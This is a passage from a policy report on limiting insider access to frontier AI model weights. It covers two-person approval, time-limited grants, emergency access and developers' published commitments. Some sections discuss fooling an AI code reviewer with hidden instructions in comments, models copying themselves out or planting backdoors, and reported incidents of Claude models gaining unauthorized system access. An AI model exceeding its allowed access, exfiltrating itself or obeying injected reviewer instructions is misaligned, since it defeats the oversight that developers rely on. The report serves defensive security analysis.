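Approval software can also count one person with two accounts as two people. In April 2024 Google announced multi-party approval for Workspace, its office software, to protect actions such as disabling multi-factor authentication. According to IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024), the feature was available to customers with multiple "super admin accounts". One administrator might hold two of these, and having two accounts is often good practice, as under the FedRAMP rule for security staff. The approval system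 therefore has to link each account to a person in the staff records and reject a request if the requesting and approving accounts belong to the same person. Shared accounts should not be able to approve requests, because nobody can tell who used them. NIST warns about that lack of accountability in its rules for shared and group accounts.

Administrators of the approval system may be able to bypass all these checks. They could add a friend to the list of approvers, reduce the required approvals from two to one, or delete the record afterward. In the tool that Alice used, an application signs the approval tokens with a key that Google manages. An administrator can't easily copy that key, but one who could install a modified version of the application might get it to sign a false approval.

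A developer can protect the approval system by requiring every change to it to go through the system itself, under rules at least as strict as those for the weights. It can also separate duties. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains that the security staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. If an administrator then changed the list of approvers, only another team could erase the record of that change, and the developer can require two people to delete or move the record.

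As a further safeguard, OpenAI configures its research infrastructure through code, and automated checks enforce the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. If these checks also cover the company's approval rules, an unauthorized change made directly on a server might last only hours. That may still be long enough to copy the weights, so the developer also needs an immediate alert when anyone changes the rules. Somebody must also hold the master account from which the rest of the system can be rebuilt, and split keys would be most useful for protecting that account.

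### Why code needs the same rule

A developer could require a second person to approve every request to open the weights and still let one engineer edit, without approval, the program that serves the model to customers. That program constantly reads the weights, so the engineer could change it to leak the weights through its answers without submitting an access request.

Google applies its rule to code for this reason. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on the code and configuration that employees deploy on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines. The check helps ensure that no employee acting alone can reach user data "directly or indirectly" without authorization and a justification. It applies whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or was accidentally given too much access. At an AI developer, an employee could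 reach the weights indirectly through training code, serving code, permitted interfaces or the settings for any of them.

The approval rule has to cover every step from writing a change to running the program. One engineer writes a change and another approves it. An automated pipeline then builds the program from the source code and installs it. If an engineer can replace the finished program, or start the pipeline with unreviewed code, the review protects only the source code in the repository. Pipelines also often hold passwords and keys, so an engineer who controls a pipeline may be able to use its permissions in place of their own.

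OpenAI requires multi-party approval to merge code into the branch from which it deploys infrastructure. It also limits who can create, access or start its deployment pipelines, so that employees can't use them to reach stored secrets. Anthropic requires additional reviews "on some changes" and gives particular teams ownership of critical parts of the code. The protection this offers depends on which changes don't get additional reviews. For example, if the serving program loads a logging tool, anyone who can change that tool without a second person's approval may be able to reach the weights, even though the tool may look unimportant.

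Reviewing every change before use can slow down repairs. Barrett and colleagues propose letting an engineer skip the usual code review for an urgent action if a second person directly authorizes the action. The engineer can then restart a failing service within minutes without having broad power to act alone, and the permanent fix can go through review the next day.

### Can an AI system be the second reviewer?

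By May 2025, Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude also sped up reviews of minor updates to changes that people had already approved. Anthropic says its new rules for code did not significantly slow its engineers, but it has published no measurements. It also doesn't say whether Claude's approval could replace a person's.

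Letting minor updates skip a second review is risky, because that is where a dishonest engineer would add a harmful line after approval. Deciding that an update is minor also requires judgment. It would be safer to have software confirm that an update changes only comments or formatting, and to send anything that affects how the program behaves back to a person.

An AI reviewer has some advantages over a human one. It can read every change in full, even when there are two thousand in a day. It owes nobody a favor, and a senior engineer can't threaten its career, although its instructions might still lead it to defer to that engineer. It is also available in the middle of the night, when the only human approver on duty may be too tired to review carefully.

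Whether a model reviewer makes the weights safer depends on whether it adds to human review or replaces it. Suppose a person misses one malicious change in ten and a model misses two in ten. If both review every change and their misses are independent, 2 percent of malicious changes get past both. If the model replaces the person, 20 percent get through. If the person reviews less carefully because the model has already checked the change, and begins to miss half, 10 percent get past both, the same share that one careful person would miss alone.

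A dishonest employee can also test different versions of a harmful change on their own copy of the model that reviews changes, or on a similar model, until one passes. A human colleague who had refused the first version would be suspicious of the second. The employee could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the code's comments. To make testing harder, a developer can keep the reviewer's exact instructions secret, limit repeated submissions and report every refusal to security staff.

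When an AI model acts as the second approver, someone has to choose the model and write its instructions. An engineer who can edit those instructions alone and then submit code to the model effectively controls both approvals, much like an administrator with two accounts. The AI reviewer's settings therefore need approval from people too. A model also can't provide the deterrent that Barrett and colleagues describe, in which employees who help with a malicious change risk disciplinary action. NIST's control calls for two authorized individuals, which on an ordinary reading means two people.

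A harder objection is that the model might itself be untrustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model could copy itself out of the company or insert backdoors into code to help future misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. A model that would do either would be a poor choice to approve changes to the code protecting its own weights. If one model writes the code and a copy of it does the review, both may also miss the same flaws. Anthropic lists separate monitoring of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) among its safeguards.

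OpenAI's framework describes a capability threshold at which a model can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review and evade many forms of monitoring. The framework does not claim that any model has reached this threshold, and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If a model did reach it, adding another expert reviewer might not help much with code the model had written, and the developer would need other protections, such as output limits.

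Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Testers had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. The models weren't reviewing code, so we can infer little about how often Claude would approve a bad change. But the incidents are some evidence against assuming that a model will keep to its assigned task when it is able to do something else.

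OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work". In the monitoring system it described in August 2026, automated investigators examine what other models do during training and testing. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

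A developer can let AI reviewers refuse or escalate a request for access to the weights, but not grant one. A wrong refusal then only delays a researcher, and a person still has to approve any request the model wrongly passes. For code changes, a model's approval could reasonably be enough when a mistake can't expose the weights, as with a correction to an internal help page. A change to the logging tool that the serving program loads would still need a person's approval.

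## How long should access last, and what happens in an emergency?

Just-in-time access is permission that a developer grants on request for one task and that expires automatically. It replaces standing access, which continues until somebody cancels it. RAND rules out standing access to weights from SL3 upward, and Anthropic's approval system withdraws each permission automatically, but neither RAND nor Anthropic specifies how many hours a permission should last.

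In a June 2024 account of its production services, Google describes a system it calls "access on demand". An engineer first becomes an eligible member of a role, which doesn't yet let them use its powers. An approved request then makes them a full member for a limited time, typically less than a day, after which full membership expires automatically.

Access can outlast the permission, though. If a storage system checks permissions only at sign-in, an engineer whose grant ends at 2 p.m. could keep reading files until the session closes. Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend that sessions expire at least once a day, which could still leave access under a four-hour grant open for another 20 hours. So when a grant ends, the system has to close open sessions, cancel temporary keys, stop programs the engineer started under the grant and delete working copies. RAND suggests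 avoiding the need for some of this cleanup, for example by letting people view code through a web page instead of downloading it.

### What thirty short grants change

An account with standing access is exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year. Replacing that access with thirty four-hour grants cuts the exposure to 120 hours, or about 1.4 percent of the year. Someone who stole the password and tried it once at a random moment would then fail more than 98 percent of the time. If each grant left a session open for a full day, the exposure would rise to 720 hours, or 8.2 percent.

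This calculation assumes that the attacker acts immediately, but one who has taken over the engineer's laptop can wait for the next grant. If the thirty grants fall at random times, an attacker who stays for a week has about a 45 percent chance of being present during at least one, rising to 92 percent after 30 days. Short grants therefore work best when the security team also finds intruders quickly.

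Expiry limits when a thief can act, but four hours is still enough time to steal a model without an output limit. A 1 TB file takes a little over 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Under RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour, a thief could take only 1.6 MB during one four-hour grant and 48 MB across all thirty.

An attacker can also request access themselves, which leaves only the approval step to stop them. Anthropic's 2025 security standard, which was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, defines them to include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. An employee who moves from standing access to being eligible to request it therefore stays in the same risk group, and a developer that counts the people with access should include everyone who is eligible.

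The shortest possible grant lets an engineer run a single command once. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes a Google security team that uses such grants when its automated tools can't make a change. The team began enforcing its access rules at the start of 2022 and reported that manual access to production fell by half from the year before. Nobody on the team can now reach production alone except through an audited emergency process. The figures are the team's own and don't cover model weights.

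Halving the number of grants probably reduces exposure more than halving their length. If a developer cuts grants from four hours to two but the work still takes four, an engineer will request two grants and the total exposure will stay the same. Google audits access requests mainly to find those that a better tool could have made unnecessary. For its most sensitive services, grants are so rare that a security team checks every one.

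### Programs that run for months

A 90-day training run needs the weights continuously for 2,160 hours, 18 times the 120 hours covered by the engineer's thirty grants. If the run depended on the engineer's own permission, it would stop after four hours. Developers therefore give the training program its own identity, called a service account. Giving that account permanent rights is the easiest way to keep the run going, but it brings back standing access in an account that no person uses and few people monitor.

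Google gives each production job cryptographic credentials when it starts, which the job uses to prove its identity to other services. Only the people responsible for a service can deploy or change jobs that have its identity. A developer could adapt this by creating a separate identity for each training run, letting it read and write only that run's saved versions of the model, and deleting it when the run ends. The developer could also replace the credentials every hour so that a stolen set would soon stop working, although an attacker who controlled the program itself would keep receiving new ones.

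Google notes that several jobs may share one identity. This would be risky for weights, because a flaw in a minor evaluation tool could expose a model in training if the tool and the training job used the same service account.

Google's cloud division also advises customers to let service accounts take on a role only when an automated task needs it. This suits a backup program that runs for ten minutes a night, since it would need access for only about 61 hours a year. It does little for a training run, which uses the weights throughout.

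### Who stays on the list?

People change jobs, so eligibility also has to end. Suppose a developer has 200 eligible employees and 40 of them a year move to work that doesn't need the weights. If the company reviews its eligibility list once a year, the list will have 40 outdated entries just before each review and about 20 on an average day. Reviewing it every three months cuts those figures to 10 and 5.

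A manager asked to review a list of 200 names may confirm them all. The developer can instead end each employee's eligibility unless their manager renews it with a current reason. It could also remove anyone who hasn't requested access for 90 days, except the few people who hold emergency access, because they may go years without needing it. In its guidance on emergency accounts, Microsoft says that credentials must not expire through lack of use, and it asks companies to review who may use the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever IT staff change.

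### When the approval system fails

A company that removes all standing access can lock itself out. Microsoft describes a case in which every administrator is eligible for the top role but none currently holds it. Activating the role requires approval, and if nobody has named an approver, by default only active administrators can approve. Since there are none, nobody can activate the role or fix the setting.

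OpenAI had a related problem in December 2024, although the cause was overloaded servers and not an approval rule. To end an outage, its engineers had to reach the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across its servers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that the load on the servers kept the engineers out, and compares this with Facebook's 2021 outage. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee access in such conditions and promised to build "break-glass mechanisms". Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also revised its break-glass procedures after two global outages in late 2025. Its plan included removing circular dependencies, in which a repair depends on a system that needs repairing.

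Break-glass access lets someone bypass normal approval in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues define it as bypassing the authorization system completely. Google's 2024 account describes a stricter policy, in which even emergency access to its most critical services requires another person's approval. The one exception is a lockout, when an engineer may log in to a machine alone.

### A failure at 3 a.m.

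Suppose a developer's main model stops answering customers at 3 a.m. The on-call engineer finds that the serving program can't load the weights after a settings change. The approval service runs on the same machines and has also failed, so nobody can approve a repair.

Beekley and Bird allow emergency ("break-glass") access only if four conditions hold: the incident needs an immediate change, the normal tools can't make it or are down, the approval process is unavailable, and the engineer is someone who should have access to the system. The approval process might still be available if one approver is asleep but another is awake. If three approvers are on call and each independently answers four calls in five, all three will miss only one call in 125. But one mobile-network failure can make all of them unreachable, and in this incident the approval service itself has failed.

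Barrett and colleagues would generally limit the emergency access route to the site reliability engineers who keep the service running. At a company that normally ignores network location when granting access, they would make the route work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical access controls. An engineer would then have to go to such a room or wake a colleague who lives nearer, which an attacker abroad with a stolen password couldn't do.

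Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, with their security keys in fireproof safes in separate places. These accounts should use a different login method from everyday administrator accounts, so that one failure doesn't disable both kinds of account. Google keeps its lockout keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Microsoft prefers emergency accounts that don't belong to any individual, but says that personal ones make it clearer who acted. If the developer uses a shared account, the safe has to record who opened it.

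Microsoft advises companies to alert other administrators every time someone signs in to an emergency account, and its example rule gives the alert the highest severity. A developer protecting weights needs this alert to work even when the approval service is down. The alert also has to reach someone who can cut the connection within minutes, because an email read the next morning would be too late to stop a 13-minute theft.

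Google logs a complete transcript of lockout sessions. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many such recordings, and that even a full transcript may be hard to audit. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so a reviewer has to replay the session to understand it. The log should also include the amount of data that left the server, measured by a separate device that the engineer can't reach.

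Barrett and colleagues suggest that engineers on some teams could review the past week's emergency access at a regular meeting. Microsoft asks reviewers to decide whether each use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then to check the logs to confirm that the person's actions fitted the purpose. A week is too long to wait when the emergency access was to model weights, so a developer could require security staff to check the outgoing data within an hour and finish the full review by the end of the next working day.

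Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing the accounts' credentials every 90 days and immediately after staff changes. A developer should also replace them after each use, because an engineer has held them and the review afterward may not find everything. If anyone who knows the combination to a safe leaves the company, the developer has to change the combination too.

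An untested emergency route may fail when someone needs it, so Microsoft recommends drills at least every 90 days, and Beekley and Bird's team practices regularly. Microsoft also advises warning the staff who monitor the accounts before each drill, but a dishonest engineer who knows the date could use the drill as cover. The developer can run drills with a harmless test file and still treat any access to the real weights as an attack.

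No frontier developer appears to have published a break-glass procedure for its weights. Google's account covers production services in general and doesn't mention weights. OpenAI's promise concerned the servers that run its products. Anthropic's 2025 report describes how employees get approval but not what happens when nobody can give it.

### The emergency route as a way in

An emergency account has to work when other systems fail, so companies exempt it from many of the usual rules. Microsoft tells customers to permanently give these accounts the top administrator role and exclude them from policies that could block a sign-in. In one guide, Microsoft says at least one account should be exempt from multi-factor authentication, but its main guidance requires a security key or certificate. A developer might abolish standing access for 200 researchers and still have two emergency accounts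 that are always active and can do more than any researcher could.

An attacker can also create the emergency. An attacker who can't get past the approval service may be able to overload it and wait for a tired engineer to open the safe. Malware already on that engineer's computer could then use the session. Microsoft requires people to use emergency accounts only from a designated secure workstation, which makes this harder. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a computer used for emergency repairs might have no internet access, which would also keep an honest engineer from sending a damaged weight file to an outside expert.

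Google's cloud documentation treats emergency access as another temporary permission with a recorded reason. This avoids keeping an account permanently active, but it won't work if the system that issues permissions has failed. A developer could use temporary permissions for most incidents and keep a sealed account for repairing the permission system, so that account would never need the right to read weights.

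### Keys that nobody can recover

Under the "irrecoverable key policy" in SL5, RAND's highest benchmark, once a key is lost there is no other way in, not even by appeal to a more senior person. RAND also ranks securing the weights well above keeping the service running. Even when the system is down, staff may not break a security rule, for example by connecting an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault.

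Restrictions that slow an emergency repair begin well below SL5. At SL3, RAND says security staff must review any sensitive action before it takes effect, and accepts that this may cause significant delay. If the 3 a.m. fault were in the weight interface's code, RAND's suggested 24-hour delay at SL4 would keep the model offline until the following night, even if every approver were available.

Making staff wait for approval during an outage can be reasonable, because a leak, unlike an outage, is permanent. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from its models. A five-hour wait for an approver costs it about $5.7 million if customers don't make up the lost use later. If a theft would cost $1 billion, emergency access that avoids the wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of theft by less than about 0.6 percentage points. The $1 billion is a guess and leaves out harm to people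 outside the company. An outage could also hurt outsiders, for instance if a hospital relied on the model, so the developer may need a substitute service that doesn't depend on the same weights.

Losing a key is different because the loss is permanent too. A developer whose only copy of a model became unreadable would have to train it again. The developer can reduce this risk without adding a recovery route by splitting the key among five people so that any three can use it together. If each person has a 2 percent chance of losing their share in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three shares that year is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 if one person holds the whole key. RAND doesn't discuss whether split keys fit its policy. They seem compatible with it, because combining three shares is the normal and only way in.

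### Shut it down, but don't copy it

An emergency route doesn't have to allow everything. Google's "safe proxies" accept only a fixed set of commands, and only the risky ones need a colleague's approval. A developer could sort its emergency powers in the same way, according to whether it could undo the damage:

| Emergency action | One person alone? | Worst result of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down or disconnect its servers | Yes | An outage |
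| Return to an earlier approved version | Yes, with an alarm | An outage, or the return of an old fault |
| Restart a server that loads the weights itself | Yes, with an alarm | An outage |
| Run unreviewed code on the weights | No | Theft |
| Copy the weights or change who has access | No | Theft |

In the 3 a.m. incident, the engineer could undo the settings change and restart the servers without opening the weight file. If that didn't work, they could direct customers to an older model and wait for a second person. The developer has to build these commands beforehand, and they must work when the approval service is down. The developer also has to exclude versions with known security flaws from what counts as "an earlier approved version".

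Contrary to the first row, Google lists turning off a service among the risky commands that need a second person. This makes sense for a search engine or a payment system, where an outage is the main harm. A developer that fears theft, or a model acting outside its control, has more reason to let one person turn the service off. An angry employee could take the product offline, but the company could restart it the next morning.

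Google's cloud division also removes some checks in an emergency while keeping others. Customers can require its engineers to get their approval before accessing their data. During an outage, engineers can skip this approval, but they must still be on the list of people allowed to reach that resource, and Google logs and audits their access. Google also lets customers use a program to approve requests by checking them against the company's ticket system. At night, such a program could approve a return to an earlier version if there was an open incident. It shouldn't approve access to the weights, because anyone able to open a false incident could then get access.

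Exceptions can outlast the emergency that justified them. An engineer who turns off a check at 3 a.m. may forget to turn it back on, and a team that uses break-glass access every week effectively has standing access again. Anthropic's 2025 plan to reduce exceptions and bypasses included better metrics to ensure staff resolve exceptions on time. The company didn't publish how many exceptions there were or how long they had lasted. A developer can treat each exception like any other grant, with a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, and have the system restore the check automatically on that date.

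## What have AI developers committed to and disclosed?

A developer can describe how it controls access to its weights without promising to keep doing so. Anthropic has published both promises and descriptions, and it has written about staff access often enough since 2023 for outsiders to compare the two.

The main commitment is in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company will "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. The specific measures may change as long as they stay at least as robust. Anthropic could therefore replace approval by a second person with another control and still keep its commitment, and it would itself judge whether the new control was as strong.

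Under the policy, Anthropic also commits either to keep the safeguards described in its risk reports as they are or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so if it dropped a control the day after publishing one, outsiders might not find out for half a year.

### From plan to practice

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in October 2024. For ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to AGORA's copy of the policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company expected this to include "weight access minimization", but did not say how many people could have access.

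Alongside that version, Anthropic published more specific plans that it labeled non-binding and still keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included second-person approval for temporary access, several levels of clearance, fake model weights as bait for intruders, and research tools that worked without direct access to the weights.

Seven months later, Anthropic reported that the approval system was running. Progress on the research tools is harder to track. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, lists projects that the company was considering in February 2026. One was a pilot in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would use software interfaces instead of the raw weights. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. Anthropic chose two other projects instead. Its researchers may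 already have had some tools like those planned, but the interface proposal suggests that part of their work still used raw weights in early 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote about staff access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and a coworker approves each request | Proposed design |
| October 2024 | The company will minimize and monitor access to weights | Expected part of a required standard |
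| October 2024 | Access is temporary and needs another employee's approval | Non-binding plan |
| May 2025 | A second party approves each request and access expires | Description of a working control |
| February 2026 | A second employee approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | Description of a working control |
| July 2026 | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Promise, with freedom to change the specifics |
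| October 2026 | AI will search development records for worrying behavior by insiders | Goal for January 2027 |

The February 2026 entry comes from a risk report in which Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights. Several add detail to the 2025 account. People using privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can connect to systems containing weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the login is valid. Other controls stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic withheld part of its description of approval by a second person, citing public safety.

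### The employees ASL-3 left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "internal employees", among others. But a footnote in version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective May 14, 2025, excluded the employees with the best opportunity to steal weights.

In the footnote, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people who neither had nor could request access to systems that process weights. The promise did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who had or could request that access, or any insider whom a foreign state had compromised.

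The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders depends on their access, not their skill. An expert hacker in the marketing department who couldn't request access would be a basic insider, while a newly hired engineer who could request four hours of access to fix a fault would be a sophisticated one.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and 200 of them are allowed to request access. A standard with this exclusion covers theft by the other 1,800, who would have to break into the system first, but not theft by the 200, who under two-party control would only have to persuade a colleague to approve a request.

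Two-party control makes sense under ASL-3 because the standard covers a criminal who takes over one of the 200 accounts. It also hinders dishonest employees, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them.

Before May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 was meant to protect against. It did not explicitly exclude an engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them to a criminal group. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this commitment shortly before applying ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its report on the new protections quoted the narrower version.

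### Why Anthropic excluded them

The policy's changelog gives one reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Because relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, Anthropic thought those employees did not significantly affect the risk.

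This argument works for an employee who wants to use the model personally, since that adds one dangerous user. It works less well for an employee who posts the weights online. A single leak could give many people an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The company can train its filters to block a jailbreak, but it cannot recall leaked weights. Anthropic may have considered such a leak very unlikely, but the changelog contains no estimate.

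The other danger was a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic expected the harm to come mainly from the model sabotaging the company's work on its own initiative, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. In October 2024 the company had taken theft more seriously, expecting such models to need protection against theft by states, especially if they sped up AI research dramatically. In March 2025 it split this threshold into a lower one, for automating entry-level research, and a higher one, for dramatic acceleration. The split may explain part of this change in view, because the argument about sabotage concerns the lower threshold.

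The February 2026 risk report kept the exclusion but explained it differently. In 2025, Anthropic had argued that its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In the new report, it acknowledged that it could not yet provide this protection, which would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations may be true, but the second is more worrying because, as models become more dangerous, they could need this protection before Anthropic can provide it.

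The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* also questions whether Anthropic meets the standard for the attackers who remain in scope. It notes that the standard covers corporate espionage teams and argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether Anthropic meets the standard depends partly on whether the exclusion of people with access to "systems that process model weights" extends to staff at outside data centers. Even inside Anthropic, that phrase could cover more people than "access to model weights" would, such as an operations engineer who restarts servers but never opens a weight file.

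### A stricter rule for everyone, including the CEO

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful rivals went ahead, the world could become more dangerous. It therefore promises only what it expects to do regardless of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models past the chemical and biological thresholds as one of these commitments.

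Anthropic's recommendations on staff access are much stricter than its promises. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on which attackers are plausible. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of such a model. ASL-3 is weaker against insiders than even RAND's SL3, which includes them in its threat model.

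The strictest recommendation on insiders, from Anthropic, applies once AI systems can automate research on a large scale. At that point, even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access" should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy, and compartments, controls or monitoring to stop employees from getting around it. These measures would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

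This goes further than preventing theft. An employee allowed to run a model without its safeguards could use it to plan an attack without copying anything, or could retrain it to follow harmful instructions. Output limits would do little to prevent either, so a developer would have to monitor what its employees ask the model to do and how they change it.

Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to this recommendation on insiders, and it is hard to tell exactly when the recommendation would apply. The company would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way likely to bring further acceleration. In July 2026 it clarified that a large contribution from AI would not be enough if other factors slowed the field and kept the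 overall pace constant. Anthropic's staff could therefore rely on AI for much of their research before the recommendation applied.

Some of Anthropic's further commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is about to develop a model past this threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that a rival has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match the rival but won't necessarily delay a model. The second commitment could in principle spread better access rules from one company to another. But Anthropic would need strong evidence that a rival had, for example, cut its access list to 20 people, and developers don't publish such figures.

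### Goals for 2027

Anthropic puts most of its plans to improve security in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. As of October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. These are meant to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise the weights or the training process. In October it added data center physical security to the roadmap because it was building more of its own data centers.

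Anthropic's goal that most directly concerns staff is to have complete, central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027. It plans to use AI to search these records for signs of theft, sabotage or worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. Such a system might detect that an engineer's access requests no longer match their project, which a colleague approving one request at a time could easily miss. It would probably also collect a lot of information about ordinary employees, and Anthropic has not said how it would handle false alarms.

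In spring 2026 Anthropic chose two experimental projects, one of which tested how its research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and limited remote connections. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, though it had not focused on giving them equivalent physical security. It planned to move some systems that run trained models into isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun adding controls identified by the project to its working systems.

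The deadlines may come late, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate large-scale research as soon as early 2027, several months before the July target for hardening its systems. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time its AI can do this, but its examples do not include the hardening project.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that these are "public goals" and not commitments, and that Anthropic decides what counts as a good argument for safety where the policy requires one. The roadmap gives outsiders dates to check, and Anthropic has recorded its delays as well as its successes. In May, for instance, it postponed the first phase of the isolation project by four and a half months to put more people on the general hardening work. But readers can't judge that work in detail, because the company redacts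 parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

### Who has checked?

Outside auditors examined Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the auditors had suggested important improvements, but it did not list them. The company also hires outside specialists to attack its systems and holds general security certifications that require audits, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. The public can learn from these that someone has examined Anthropic's security program, but not whether a researcher with a willing approver could copy a model.

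Anthropic's 2026 policy adds a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time but would not judge whether the company's controls work.

A full review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its redactions prevent an outside safety researcher from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. In a full review, at least one outside reviewer sees each section with only legally required redactions, so a reviewer could read the passage about second-person approval that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their findings but does not let them reveal confidential information.

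Employees provide another check. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 of them. It previously promised the reports to all staff with regular clearance, but decided some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

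The policy therefore sets a minimum of 200 readers for a report but no maximum number of people with access to the weights. The other relevant figure Anthropic has published is the share of its employees who work on security or related tasks, which was 5.2 percent in May 2025. The standard's target was roughly 5 to 10 percent. Since Anthropic set a target for its security staff and reported the result, it could presumably do the same for the number of people with access to weights, at least as a range.

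Risk reports can also reveal misuse of legitimate access. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after this access had been possible for several weeks.

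### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe multi-party approval, but they differ in when it applies. Anthropic ties its ASL-3 protections to a model's capabilities, whereas OpenAI's framework lists the control for unreleased weights. Under a rule based on release, a weak experimental model could get the same treatment as a dangerous one. This is inconvenient, but the developer doesn't have to test the model before deciding who may access its weights. The developer does have to make clear whether "unreleased weights" includes those of a model that customers can already use through an online service, since those weights are still secret.

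Google DeepMind recommends least privilege for weights, but the details in the table come from other parts of Google and concern production services in general.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | For weights and other sensitive resources | For unreleased weights and for weight storage in the research environment | For sensitive production services; weights not mentioned |
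| Time limit | Access expires; length not published | Access expires unless renewed; length not published | Typically less than a day, for production services |
| Maximum number of people | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Emergency access | Not published | Promised for servers that run its products, not specifically for weights | Described for production services, not specifically for weights |

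Most entries in the table are companies' descriptions of their practices at the time of writing, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. Google has published the most about how emergency access works, for example, but an outsider can't tell whether Google DeepMind applies the same procedure to its weights. A company that publishes nothing might also have stricter rules than one that explains its system in detail.

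### How much can outsiders hold them to?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median score was 18 percent.

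These grades cover far more than access to weights. The closest category is risk treatment, which combines protection against theft with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score in that category was 21 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, both in that category and overall. Most companies therefore fell far short of what their competitors had already put in writing, so the comparison of a young industry with aviation only partly explains the low scores.

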